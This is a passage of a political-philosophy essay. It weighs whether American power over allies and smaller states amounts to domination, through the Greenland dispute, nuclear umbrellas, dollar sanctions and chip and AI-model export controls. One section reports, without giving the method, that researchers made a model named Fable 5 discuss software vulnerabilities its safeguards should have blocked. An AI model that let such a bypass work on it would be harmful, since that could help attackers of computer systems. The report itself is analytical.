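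Trump gave way on 21 January. According to AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026), he first ruled out force and then, after talks with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, dropped the tariffs that would have hit eight countries from 1 February. He stood to gain little extra military access to Greenland, so the dispute was largely over who would have the final say. Under a defence agreement of 1951, updated in 2004, Washington could already send more troops almost as it pleased, AFP noted, so long as it told the Danish and Greenlandic authorities first. It had one base on the island, down from about fifty at the height of the Cold War, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) reported that American negotiators wanted to remove any limits, including the existing duty to "consult with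 and inform" Denmark and Greenland before significant changes.

The agreement the three governments signed in September leaves the answer somewhat unclear. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reproduces the text, in which the governments reaffirm Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base, open sites at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and "establish additional defense areas". The parties must agree on the details of any additional area, and if they have not agreed within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause does not specify whether Denmark could refuse a new base outright or only argue about its size and location.

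Leaving looks harder than it was for France. The parties wrote that they wished to reinforce the "permanent nature" of the arrangements. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), the agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent, so the new state would inherit the American bases. But Greenland's parliament approved the deal without opposition in November, and Denmark's followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said the vote proved that Greenlanders could stand firm in their rights. Reuters also quoted Naaja Nathanielsen, a Greenlandic member of the Danish parliament, who said that the past two years had seeped "into every aspect of our lives". A unanimous vote that follows threats is weak evidence of free consent, although Denmark kept the sovereignty that Trump had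 set out to take.

It is harder to say what stopped him. Members of Congress from both parties objected, European governments prepared to retaliate on trade, and markets had fallen. Cyprus Mail's *EU leaders to reassess US ties despite Trump U-turn on Greenland* (2026) described a rebound after he backed down. These are real checks that don't depend on Trump's goodwill, but Denmark had them because it is a rich democracy inside the European Union, and Taiwan in 1988 had very few checks of this kind.

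### Other umbrellas

European governments had begun looking for a second source of protection before the dispute. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and involve several European partners in its deterrent. The French president would still decide alone whether to use the weapons. In 2025 France had about 290 warheads and Britain about 225, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile.

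Poland or Germany would still depend on a foreign government's decision to fight if it replaced American protection with French protection, but having both would be better. If an attacker thinks the United States and France each have a 5 percent chance of fighting, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one fights is 9.75 percent. Either protector's threat to withdraw then carries less weight. In practice, the decisions would hardly be independent, since each government would be watching the other.

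East Asia has no second nuclear umbrella to turn to, so the discussion there is about national weapons. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States had offered South Korea a joint group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea had reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the American president kept the final decision on using nuclear weapons. In December 2025 an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government quickly restated its policy against them. A national arsenal would give either country counter-power of its own, unless AI someday undermines nuclear deterrence. It would also frighten neighbouring countries, and the years of building it would be dangerous.

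### What the five questions show

The American umbrella mostly affects an ally's choices about defence, such as its weapons, its bases and the wars it joins. In Italy, American power extended to an election, and in Denmark to territory. Soviet power extended to everything a government might do.

*Acting at will* means different things when a state is helping an ally and when it is coercing one. Since December 2023, American law has forbidden a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no law can make a president fight for an ally. On coercion, NATO members promise in Article 1 of their treaty not to threaten force in ways inconsistent with the UN Charter, but that promise did not prevent the threats over Greenland.

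The *cost to the holder* is higher when the ally has more and richer friends. Washington lost little by pressing Taiwan, but seizing Greenland might have ended NATO. *Exit* has generally been peaceful, but its risks differ by country. France would have risked little by leaving, while South Korea might not have survived it. *Counter-power* varies just as much. France had its own nuclear weapons, while Taiwan relied on the country that was pressing it.

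The Soviet Union dominated Hungary and Czechoslovakia by any reasonable standard. The United States did not dominate France after 1966. South Korea in 1976 and Taiwan in 1988 were much closer to Hungary on exit and counter-power than the usual contrast between the two blocs suggests, although American power over them was narrower and Washington did not use its army against them. Denmark falls between these two cases and France. The premise that most states already live under unchecked power therefore holds for some American allies at some times. Because conditions under the nuclear umbrella varied this much, an argument about whether they were tolerable needs to specify the ally.

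## Dollar primacy and financial sanctions

Dollar primacy, the dollar's central place in reserves, trade and payments, gives the United States leverage even over states it has never promised to defend, because hardly any state can do without the currency. Ireland, for example, has never joined a military alliance, but its airlines still buy aircraft and fuel in dollars.

### How a payment passes through New York

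Suppose a firm in Karachi buys tea worth $200,000 from a firm in Mombasa. Neither is American, and the tea never goes near the United States. They use dollars because Mombasa's tea auction does, and because a Kenyan exporter has little use for Pakistani rupees. The payment takes four steps:

1. The importer's bank in Karachi debits the importer. It cannot send dollars straight to Kenya, because banks settle large dollar payments through accounts in the United States. It therefore keeps an account at a New York bank, its "correspondent".
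2. The Karachi bank instructs its correspondent through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries messages among more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT holds no money and moves none.
3. The correspondent debits the Karachi bank's account and pays the New York correspondent of the exporter's bank. It usually does so through CHIPS, a private system that offsets what large banks owe one another, or through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.
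4. The second correspondent credits the Kenyan bank's account, and the Kenyan bank credits the exporter.

American law applies to the payment in New York, where both correspondent banks must check it against the US Treasury's sanctions list. If the exporter is on the list, they must freeze the money, and the importer cannot get it back without a licence. The foreign firms may also be liable. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions*, a law firm's note on the Treasury's sanctions office, explains that non-Americans can be punished for "causing" Americans to break the rules. In 2017 the Singaporean company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay $12 million because the subsidiary had used a dollar account in Singapore to pay suppliers on Iranian energy projects. The payments had passed through American banks, which did not know their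 purpose.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions bind Americans, including American banks, so they affect any payment that passes through those banks. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties for business that has no American connection. If the Karachi firm paid a sanctioned supplier in euros through a Frankfurt bank, no American bank would be involved. But Washington could still punish the Frankfurt bank by forbidding American banks to keep an account for it.

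Most banks will not take that risk. If business with a sanctioned country earns a bank 1 percent of its profits and business that needs dollars earns it 40 percent, it should drop the sanctioned country when the chance of losing the dollar business exceeds 2.5 percent. The Treasury can therefore deter a bank without punishing it.

Secondary sanctions use access to American banks to control a German bank's dealings with a third country, which is interference on the republican definition. Many primary sanctions can reasonably be defended as the United States choosing whom its own banks will serve, as any country may, but this defence is weaker for secondary sanctions.

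BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, showed other banks how expensive a violation could be. *BNP Paribas Admits Guilt and Agrees to Pay $8.9 Billion Fine* (Protess and Silver-Greenberg, 2014) reports that between 2002 and 2012 the bank hid the names of sanctioned clients in payments that passed through the American financial system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions* records that it pleaded guilty in 2014, forfeited more than $8.8 billion and paid a fine of $140 million. Some of its business units also lost the right to clear dollars for a year. The business was with Sudan, Cuba and Iran, and much of it was legal in France. When President François Hollande raised the case with Barack Obama, Obama replied that American presidents do not meddle in prosecutions. That was a real limit on the president's personal power,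 but the French had no part in making the law that prosecutors were enforcing.

### Iran and the failure of INSTEX

In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about thirty Iranian banks on the European Union's orders, while members of Congress were preparing penalties for SWIFT and its directors. The banks could no longer exchange standard payment instructions with most of the world. The disconnection, a European oil embargo and American pressure on other buyers together roughly halved Iran's oil exports. The banks regained access in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

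The second round of sanctions is a better test of American power, because Europe opposed it. Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and restored the American sanctions by November. The EU extended its Blocking Statute to forbid European companies to obey the restored sanctions, but most obeyed them anyway. The French oil company Total, which had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, gave up a large Iranian gas project. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks that November, this time without a European order.

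France, Germany and Britain then tried to build a channel that Washington could not block. In January 2019 they founded INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in Paris. It was designed so that no money would cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company bought €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm, the Italian company would pay the German one and the hospital would pay the farm. INSTEX would match the claims in Europe, and a partner body would match those in Iran.

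Such a channel can settle only as much as the smaller of the two trade flows. European companies had stopped buying Iranian oil, so they owed Iran very little that INSTEX could set against European exports. The governments also limited the channel at first to food, medicine and medical goods, most of which American sanctions already exempted. Even so, a senior Treasury official warned the head of INSTEX in May 2019 that INSTEX and anyone who used it might lose access to the American financial system.

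INSTEX reported one transaction, a delivery of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European states, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran was a difficult partner because it wanted to sell oil and had little interest in a channel for medicine. But the owners included three of the world's largest economies, and in four years they had not provided a usable way round the dollar.

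Other methods worked better. For years Iran sold most of its oil to small Chinese refineries, often at a discount, and was paid through small banks that did little business in dollars. Firms that barely use the dollar system can leave it most easily, because the United States has less to threaten them with.

### Russia's reserves

Russia had prepared for sanctions. By January 2022 only about a tenth of its central bank's reserves were in dollars, while about a third were in euros. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. Most of the frozen money was in Europe, chiefly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, and very little was in the United States.

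This was the power of a coalition rather than of the dollar alone. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, its members were a capable team because they could rely on one another to act within days. Leaving the dollar had not protected Russia from them. The freeze does not show that the coalition had invaded Russia's basic liberties, since those do not include conquering a neighbour. But the means it used would work just as well against a state that had attacked nobody. In August 2021, after the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. In February 2022, Joe Biden set half of it aside, pending claims by relatives of Americans killed on 11 September 2001, a decision on which Afghans had no vote.

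### How many states are leaving the dollar

If the freeze frightened other governments, they might hold fewer dollars. In 2015 the dollar made up 64 percent of the world's foreign-exchange reserves. Its share fell from 57.18 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 56.70 percent in the second, when reserves totaled $13.22 trillion, according to International Monetary Fund figures in EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026).

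A few countries account for most of the decline in the dollar's share of world reserves. In the New York Fed's *Are Central Banks Moving Out of Dollar Assets?* (2026), Linda Goldberg, Oliver Hannaoui and Sneha Parthasarathy separate two causes. The average share falls when a country moves its existing reserves out of dollars, but also when a country that holds a relatively small share of its reserves in dollars builds up those reserves, even if it sells no dollars. Switzerland pulled down the average in this second way between 2015 and 2019 while raising its own dollar share. Over the same years, China and Russia accounted for most of the deliberate shift. From 2019 to 2023, the 62 countries with complete data moved slightly towards the dollar. The paper attributes almost the whole decline in that period to China, Russia, Mexico and Morocco, using estimates of their holdings.

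Reserve figures also exclude some of the dollars that governments control. Brad Setser and Alex Etra point out in *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that China's state banks have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. They conclude that states are moving dollars to other public investors rather than abandoning the dollar.

EconoTimes describes a World Gold Council survey in which 74 percent of 76 central banks expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years. But not every country can act on that expectation. Goldberg and Hannaoui (2026), in *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves*, find that diversification is more common where reserves are large enough to cover a country's need for ready money. A poor country whose reserves cover three months of imports needs to hold them in the currency its suppliers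 accept.

Payments matter more than reserves for sanctions, and alternatives to dollar payments are growing from a low base. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles payments in yuan, handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. CHIPS, a clearing system for dollar payments, handles that much in two to three weeks. India lets exporters and importers settle in rupees, and Russia and China conduct most of their trade with each other in their own currencies. But after Biden threatened foreign banks that served Russia's war industry in December 2023, several Chinese banks delayed or refused even yuan payments from Russia because they wanted to keep their dollar business elsewhere.

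### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Besides adversaries such as Iran and Russia, the United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The court has 125 member states, including Japan and many NATO members. Trump authorised the sanctions by executive order in February 2025, and the State Department sanctioned four judges that June. According to Willkie's *United States sanctions four ICC judges* (2025), two had authorised an investigation into American personnel in Afghanistan, and two had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Nicolas Guillou of France, one of the judges sanctioned later, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that an online travel agency had cancelled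 his booking at a French hotel.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Washington had by then sanctioned more than a dozen people, including the Court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane. The Treasury licensed the Court's suppliers to keep working with it for 180 days and issued separate exemptions for information technology, pensions and detainees. The State Department said the delay would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that he also said the United States expected its allies to join in.

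The executive committee of the Court's members called for the immediate revocation of the sanctions. But *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that, as the members' annual meeting opened on 30 November, several diplomats said privately that the Court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". They expected to agree on who might lead talks with Washington, though not on reforms. The threat had begun to affect their discussions months before the licence expires on 7 April 2027 and the full ban on services begins.

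The American government objects that the Court claims the right to try Americans, although the United States never joined it and Americans have no vote in it. Republicans should take this complaint seriously, because they think unaccountable power is wrong. Part of the answer is that the Court tries citizens of non-members mainly for crimes on its members' territory, and any country may try a foreigner for a crime committed there. The Court also works under published rules, must defer to genuine national prosecutions, and has no police. Whether it may try another country's sitting leader is a harder legal question, on which lawyers disagree. Through its sanctions, the United States decides that question alone, without putting it to a neutral body, and makes everyone who serves the Court bear the consequences.

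Sanctioning the Court also limits the freedom of its members. They chose to pool a power that each already had, and every people could do the same at once, so the choice passes Pettit's test for a sovereign liberty. The members are like Gädeke's violinist, because none of them can maintain an international court alone.

Europeans still have ways to resist. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to apply the Blocking Statute before the licence expires. What happened in 2018 suggests that this would not be enough, because a bank that fears losing access to dollars will risk a European fine. Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) makes what seems a more promising proposal, that the EU give the Court access to the European Central Bank and other public banking. A central bank can move euros without a New York correspondent, and punishing the European Central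 Bank would be a far bigger step for Washington than punishing a commercial bank. But access to public banking would not replace the American software the Court uses, for which it currently depends on a Treasury exemption.

### What limits the power

American presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them block foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that vote, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. In January 2025 a bill to impose sanctions on the Court failed in the Senate, and Trump imposed them by executive order nine days later.

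Courts have done more. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates, on the ground that it violated their freedom of speech. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 act does not allow presidents to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block property, which the act grants explicitly. Three International Criminal Court judges are now suing to overturn both their own sanctions and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A victory would be an important check. But American courts decide whether the president has exceeded American law, and a sanction that American law permits can still leave a foreign people with no say.

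The other restraint is the danger of driving users away. Jack Lew, Obama's treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overuse of sanctions could push business out of the American financial system. The danger is real, but users would leave slowly and the harm would fall mostly on later governments, so a president who wants a result this year has little reason to give the danger much weight. Judging by the New York Fed's figures, the sanctions of the past decade seem to have caused no general exit outside a few large countries.

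Users stay partly because the dollar is useful. Dollar markets are large enough to trade in quickly, and each firm gains from using the same currency as the others. In 2008 and 2020, the Federal Reserve also lent dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines, exchanges of currency that it later reversed, which kept banks abroad from failing. These benefits may make American power worth accepting, but they do not limit that power, just as a slave-owner's generosity does not limit his power over his slaves.

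### Interest rates

The United States can also do great harm through the dollar without targeting anyone. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised its main interest rate to around 20 percent in 1981 to stop inflation at home. Much of Latin America had borrowed dollars at rates that moved with American ones. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not repay its loans, and a decade of debt crises followed across the region, doing far more damage to Mexico than any sanction has.

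Whether this was domination depends on the theory. The Federal Reserve was an agent and could foresee some harm abroad, so Mexico's position differed somewhat from Egypt's when Egypt depended only on Ethiopian rain. But the Federal Reserve could not raise rates for Mexico alone, and its legal mandate concerned American prices and employment. On an agent-based view such as Pettit's, such a side effect is usually a serious vulnerability rather than control of another's choices. People who think institutions can dominate without anyone intending it will disagree.

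Decisions about individual countries are different. In 2008 the Federal Reserve gave swap lines to Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore but refused one to Iceland, whose banks then collapsed. Refusing help is not in itself interference, and the Federal Reserve had financial reasons for refusing. In October 2025, however, while the US Treasury was arranging a $20 billion swap line for Argentina, Trump said that the United States would not be generous if President Javier Milei's side lost the coming elections. George Marshall gave Italian voters a similar warning in 1948.

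### How far the dollar power is unchecked

Secondary sanctions mainly affect trade and finance, and through these they also affect a state's laws and its membership of international bodies. An American president needs a legal basis to use them but can easily find one. The immediate harm to the United States is low when the target is small, higher when it is a large trading partner, and very high if the United States would have to cut off Europe's or China's main banks. States can move outside the system at the margins, but most would need many years to leave it, as the failure of INSTEX showed. China has substantial power to resist. The EU also has a good deal, though it failed to use it in 2018. Countries such as Kenya and Pakistan have almost none.

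Sanctions also often fail to make the target comply. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine, and Iran expanded its nuclear work after 2018. A state that can make another's choice ruinously expensive still has power over that choice, but less than if it could make the choice itself.

For most small and medium-sized states, the first premise of the reply is therefore stronger here than it was for alliances. They depend on a system in which one government can punish them for lawful business with others, and few of them could stop it from doing so.

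## Control of chips, software and AI models

The dollar system is one of several networks through which a government can put pressure on people it does not govern. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that most networks develop hubs, and that a state that controls a hub can use other states' dependence on that hub as a weapon. They disagree with the many scholars who had expected globalisation to spread power out by making each country depend on many others.

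Hubs form because newcomers tend to join whatever most others have already joined. In the simplest mathematical model, a newcomer's chance of joining a hub is proportional to the number of connections the hub already has. If one messaging system links 90 banks and its rival links 10, the next bank will choose the larger system with probability 0.9. If a hub's attraction grows faster than its size, perhaps because larger systems are also cheaper to run, one hub eventually ends up with nearly all the connections. This can happen without any government planning it, since banks joined SWIFT because other banks were on it.

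Farrell and Newman describe two ways to use a hub. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate, is the ability to monitor what passes through. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained payment records from SWIFT, which kept copies of its messages at a data centre in Virginia. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off, as happened to Iran's banks in 2012. A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub in these ways. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could watch much of the internet's traffic but was far less able to shut foreigners out, because its institutions were suited to surveillance and not to exclusion.

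### Huawei, chipmaking machines and the three tiers

The supply chain for advanced chips has several chokepoints, and the United States used them first against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In May 2019, after American prosecutors had accused Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, the Commerce Department barred companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan until 2020, when the department extended its rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. Nearly every advanced factory used some, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

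It also changed an ally's policy. In January 2020 Britain decided, against American advice, to let Huawei supply part of its 5G mobile network, but in July it reversed the decision. Rebels in the governing party were pressing for this anyway, but the official reason was that Huawei would now have to use substitute chips whose security British experts could not vouch for.

The Netherlands also has a chokepoint, because ASML is the only company that makes machines for printing the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019. In 2023 it restricted exports of some older machines, and Japan adopted similar rules.

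In October 2022 Washington extended its controls from one company to the whole of China, denying it the fastest AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips, and the help of American engineers in making them. The rule covered AI chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with the A800, which computed as fast as its A100 but escaped the rule by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Washington closed this loophole a year later.

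China has been trying to leave the system ever since, and Brookings notes that it is seeking to bring nearly every part of the chip supply chain home. In 2023, three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the belief that chips are a permanent chokepoint. That is probably right about China, which has a huge market and its own engineers. A smaller country under the same controls would have a much smaller market and far fewer engineers to draw on.

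In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted every country into one of three tiers. Eighteen close partners got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under American arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced caps, generally about 50,000 leading chips each up to 2027. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle tier. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The tiers could have made a country's computing power depend on a ranking that only Washington could change, but the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

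### China's rare earths

China used a chokepoint against the United States in the same year. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Licences came slowly, and Ford halted a Chicago factory for a week in May. Several European suppliers also stopped production lines, although their governments had no part in the dispute.

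The United States also looked for chokepoints it could use against China. In May the Commerce Department sent private letters telling the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell there. It withdrew those restrictions in early July, after China agreed at talks in London to speed up rare-earth exports. The United States had treated its export controls as matters of national security, but it lifted this one in exchange for rare-earth magnets.

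The dispute resumed on 29 September, when Washington extended its blacklists to any company that a listed company owned by half or more. On 9 October China added five more metals to its export controls and said that foreign goods containing even 0.1 percent by value of certain Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence. This copied the American method against Huawei, in which a government claims authority over a product made elsewhere because of a small ingredient. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. After he met Xi Jinping in Busan on 30 October, China suspended its October rules for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff imposed over fentanyl. China kept the April licensing system, so it could still apply the same pressure again.

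Neither the United States nor China could cut off the other without suffering for it, which is a real but unpleasant check on both. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that China would see stricter American chip controls as a breach of the Busan arrangement. Few other countries can threaten a response that would make Washington hesitate over a new chip rule.

### The June 2026 suspension

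On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

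The next day, a Friday, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

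The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the hub was on American soil, but it was unclear whether American law let the government close it.

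Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including a much smaller one of its own, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it suggests that the danger specific to Fable 5 was smaller than the order implied.

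Allies got no exemption. Britain spent the weekend asking for one, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The following week, at a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in Évian, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed that the models' dangers were a "wake-up call" but called the American response "strictly nationalist". Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) also quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who said more mildly that nobody had done anything wrong yet, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observes that the European Union had to negotiate with the American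 government over an American company's product.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity to it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which "reserves the right" to reconsider and to impose a licence requirement again.

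### How much the order proves

A critic of American power can cite the episode as evidence of domination, because Washington cut off its closest allies within hours and without published criteria. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that countries which depend on American frontier AI risk losing access "at will", which is close to the republican definition of unchecked power.

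A defender can answer that governments have always controlled exports of dangerous technology, that Americans lost the models too, and that the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The practical harm was also limited, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale before it became unavailable, and its predecessor still worked.

The point about Americans is weaker than it looks, because Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart, and when the government began to make exceptions, it started with American organisations. Anthropic's inability to sort its users protected foreigners, because the order could not cut them off without also harming Americans. If developers learn to verify nationality, the US government will be able to exclude one country with little harm to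 its own citizens.

The security justification deserves more weight. A government that learns on a Thursday that a model may help hostile spies break into computers cannot hold a public consultation before Friday evening. But a good reason for using a power does not make that power accountable. For republicans, accountability depends on whether anyone could have made Washington produce its evidence, or lift the order if the evidence was poor. Foreign governments could only ask Washington to do so, but some Americans could try to make it. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions on 18 June, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter of protest, and a customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike the order down.

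The order required nothing of those governments, though, which counts against calling it domination in the full sense. Refusing to sell a state something, like refusing to defend it, is not in itself control, and no people has a basic liberty to use another's AI. It becomes control when access depends on the state's other choices. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a vast data centre. The events of June showed other governments what they might lose if they refused similar terms.

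Hubs also make surveillance possible. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it has now promised to report malicious activity to the US government. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it also means that foreign ministries and companies that use Fable leave a month of records with a firm subject to American law.

### What governments have done since

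The US government has kept the ability to restrict access to American AI models. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. By July, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, an almost completely ad hoc licensing regime had emerged, which the government denied running. Officials were reportedly working with developers on voluntary standards that would make decisions more predictable. Predictable rules would also help foreigners, but Washington and American companies were writing them between themselves.

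European governments protested but also moved closer to the United States. In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that an EU delegation was also in the United States to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details. Austria instead urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). In Britain, advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next prime minister, were drafting a strategy to reduce dependence on American technology companies. In October, the cut-off was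 still strengthening Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, as Reiners observes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026).

Talks and supply-chain agreements may make another sudden cut-off less likely, but on their own they do not require the US government to consult anyone before ordering one.

### How much sovereignty a smaller state can buy

"AI sovereignty" can mean anything from training a leading model domestically to keeping a backup model on a government server. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines which versions are realistic for states without a leading developer. Woodward and Rogoyski are at the University of Surrey in the UK, one of the countries that lost access.

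They think that training at the frontier is out of reach for nearly everyone. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars. Older capabilities get cheaper quickly, though. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model costs C to train today, matching it after t months therefore costs about C × 2^(−t/8), even without cheaper chips. A model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million to match two years later. But spending on the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate the leader would by then be spending $1.2 billion, so a determined state could afford to match the old model and still fall further behind.

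Spending on national AI projects has not made countries independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 percent of these projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build their own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still use American chips.

They recommend cheaper forms of control:

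| What the state controls | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run openly available or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government revoking access |
| Its own data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for laws and institutions | Foreigners seeing sensitive information |
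| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by the global market |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it buys |

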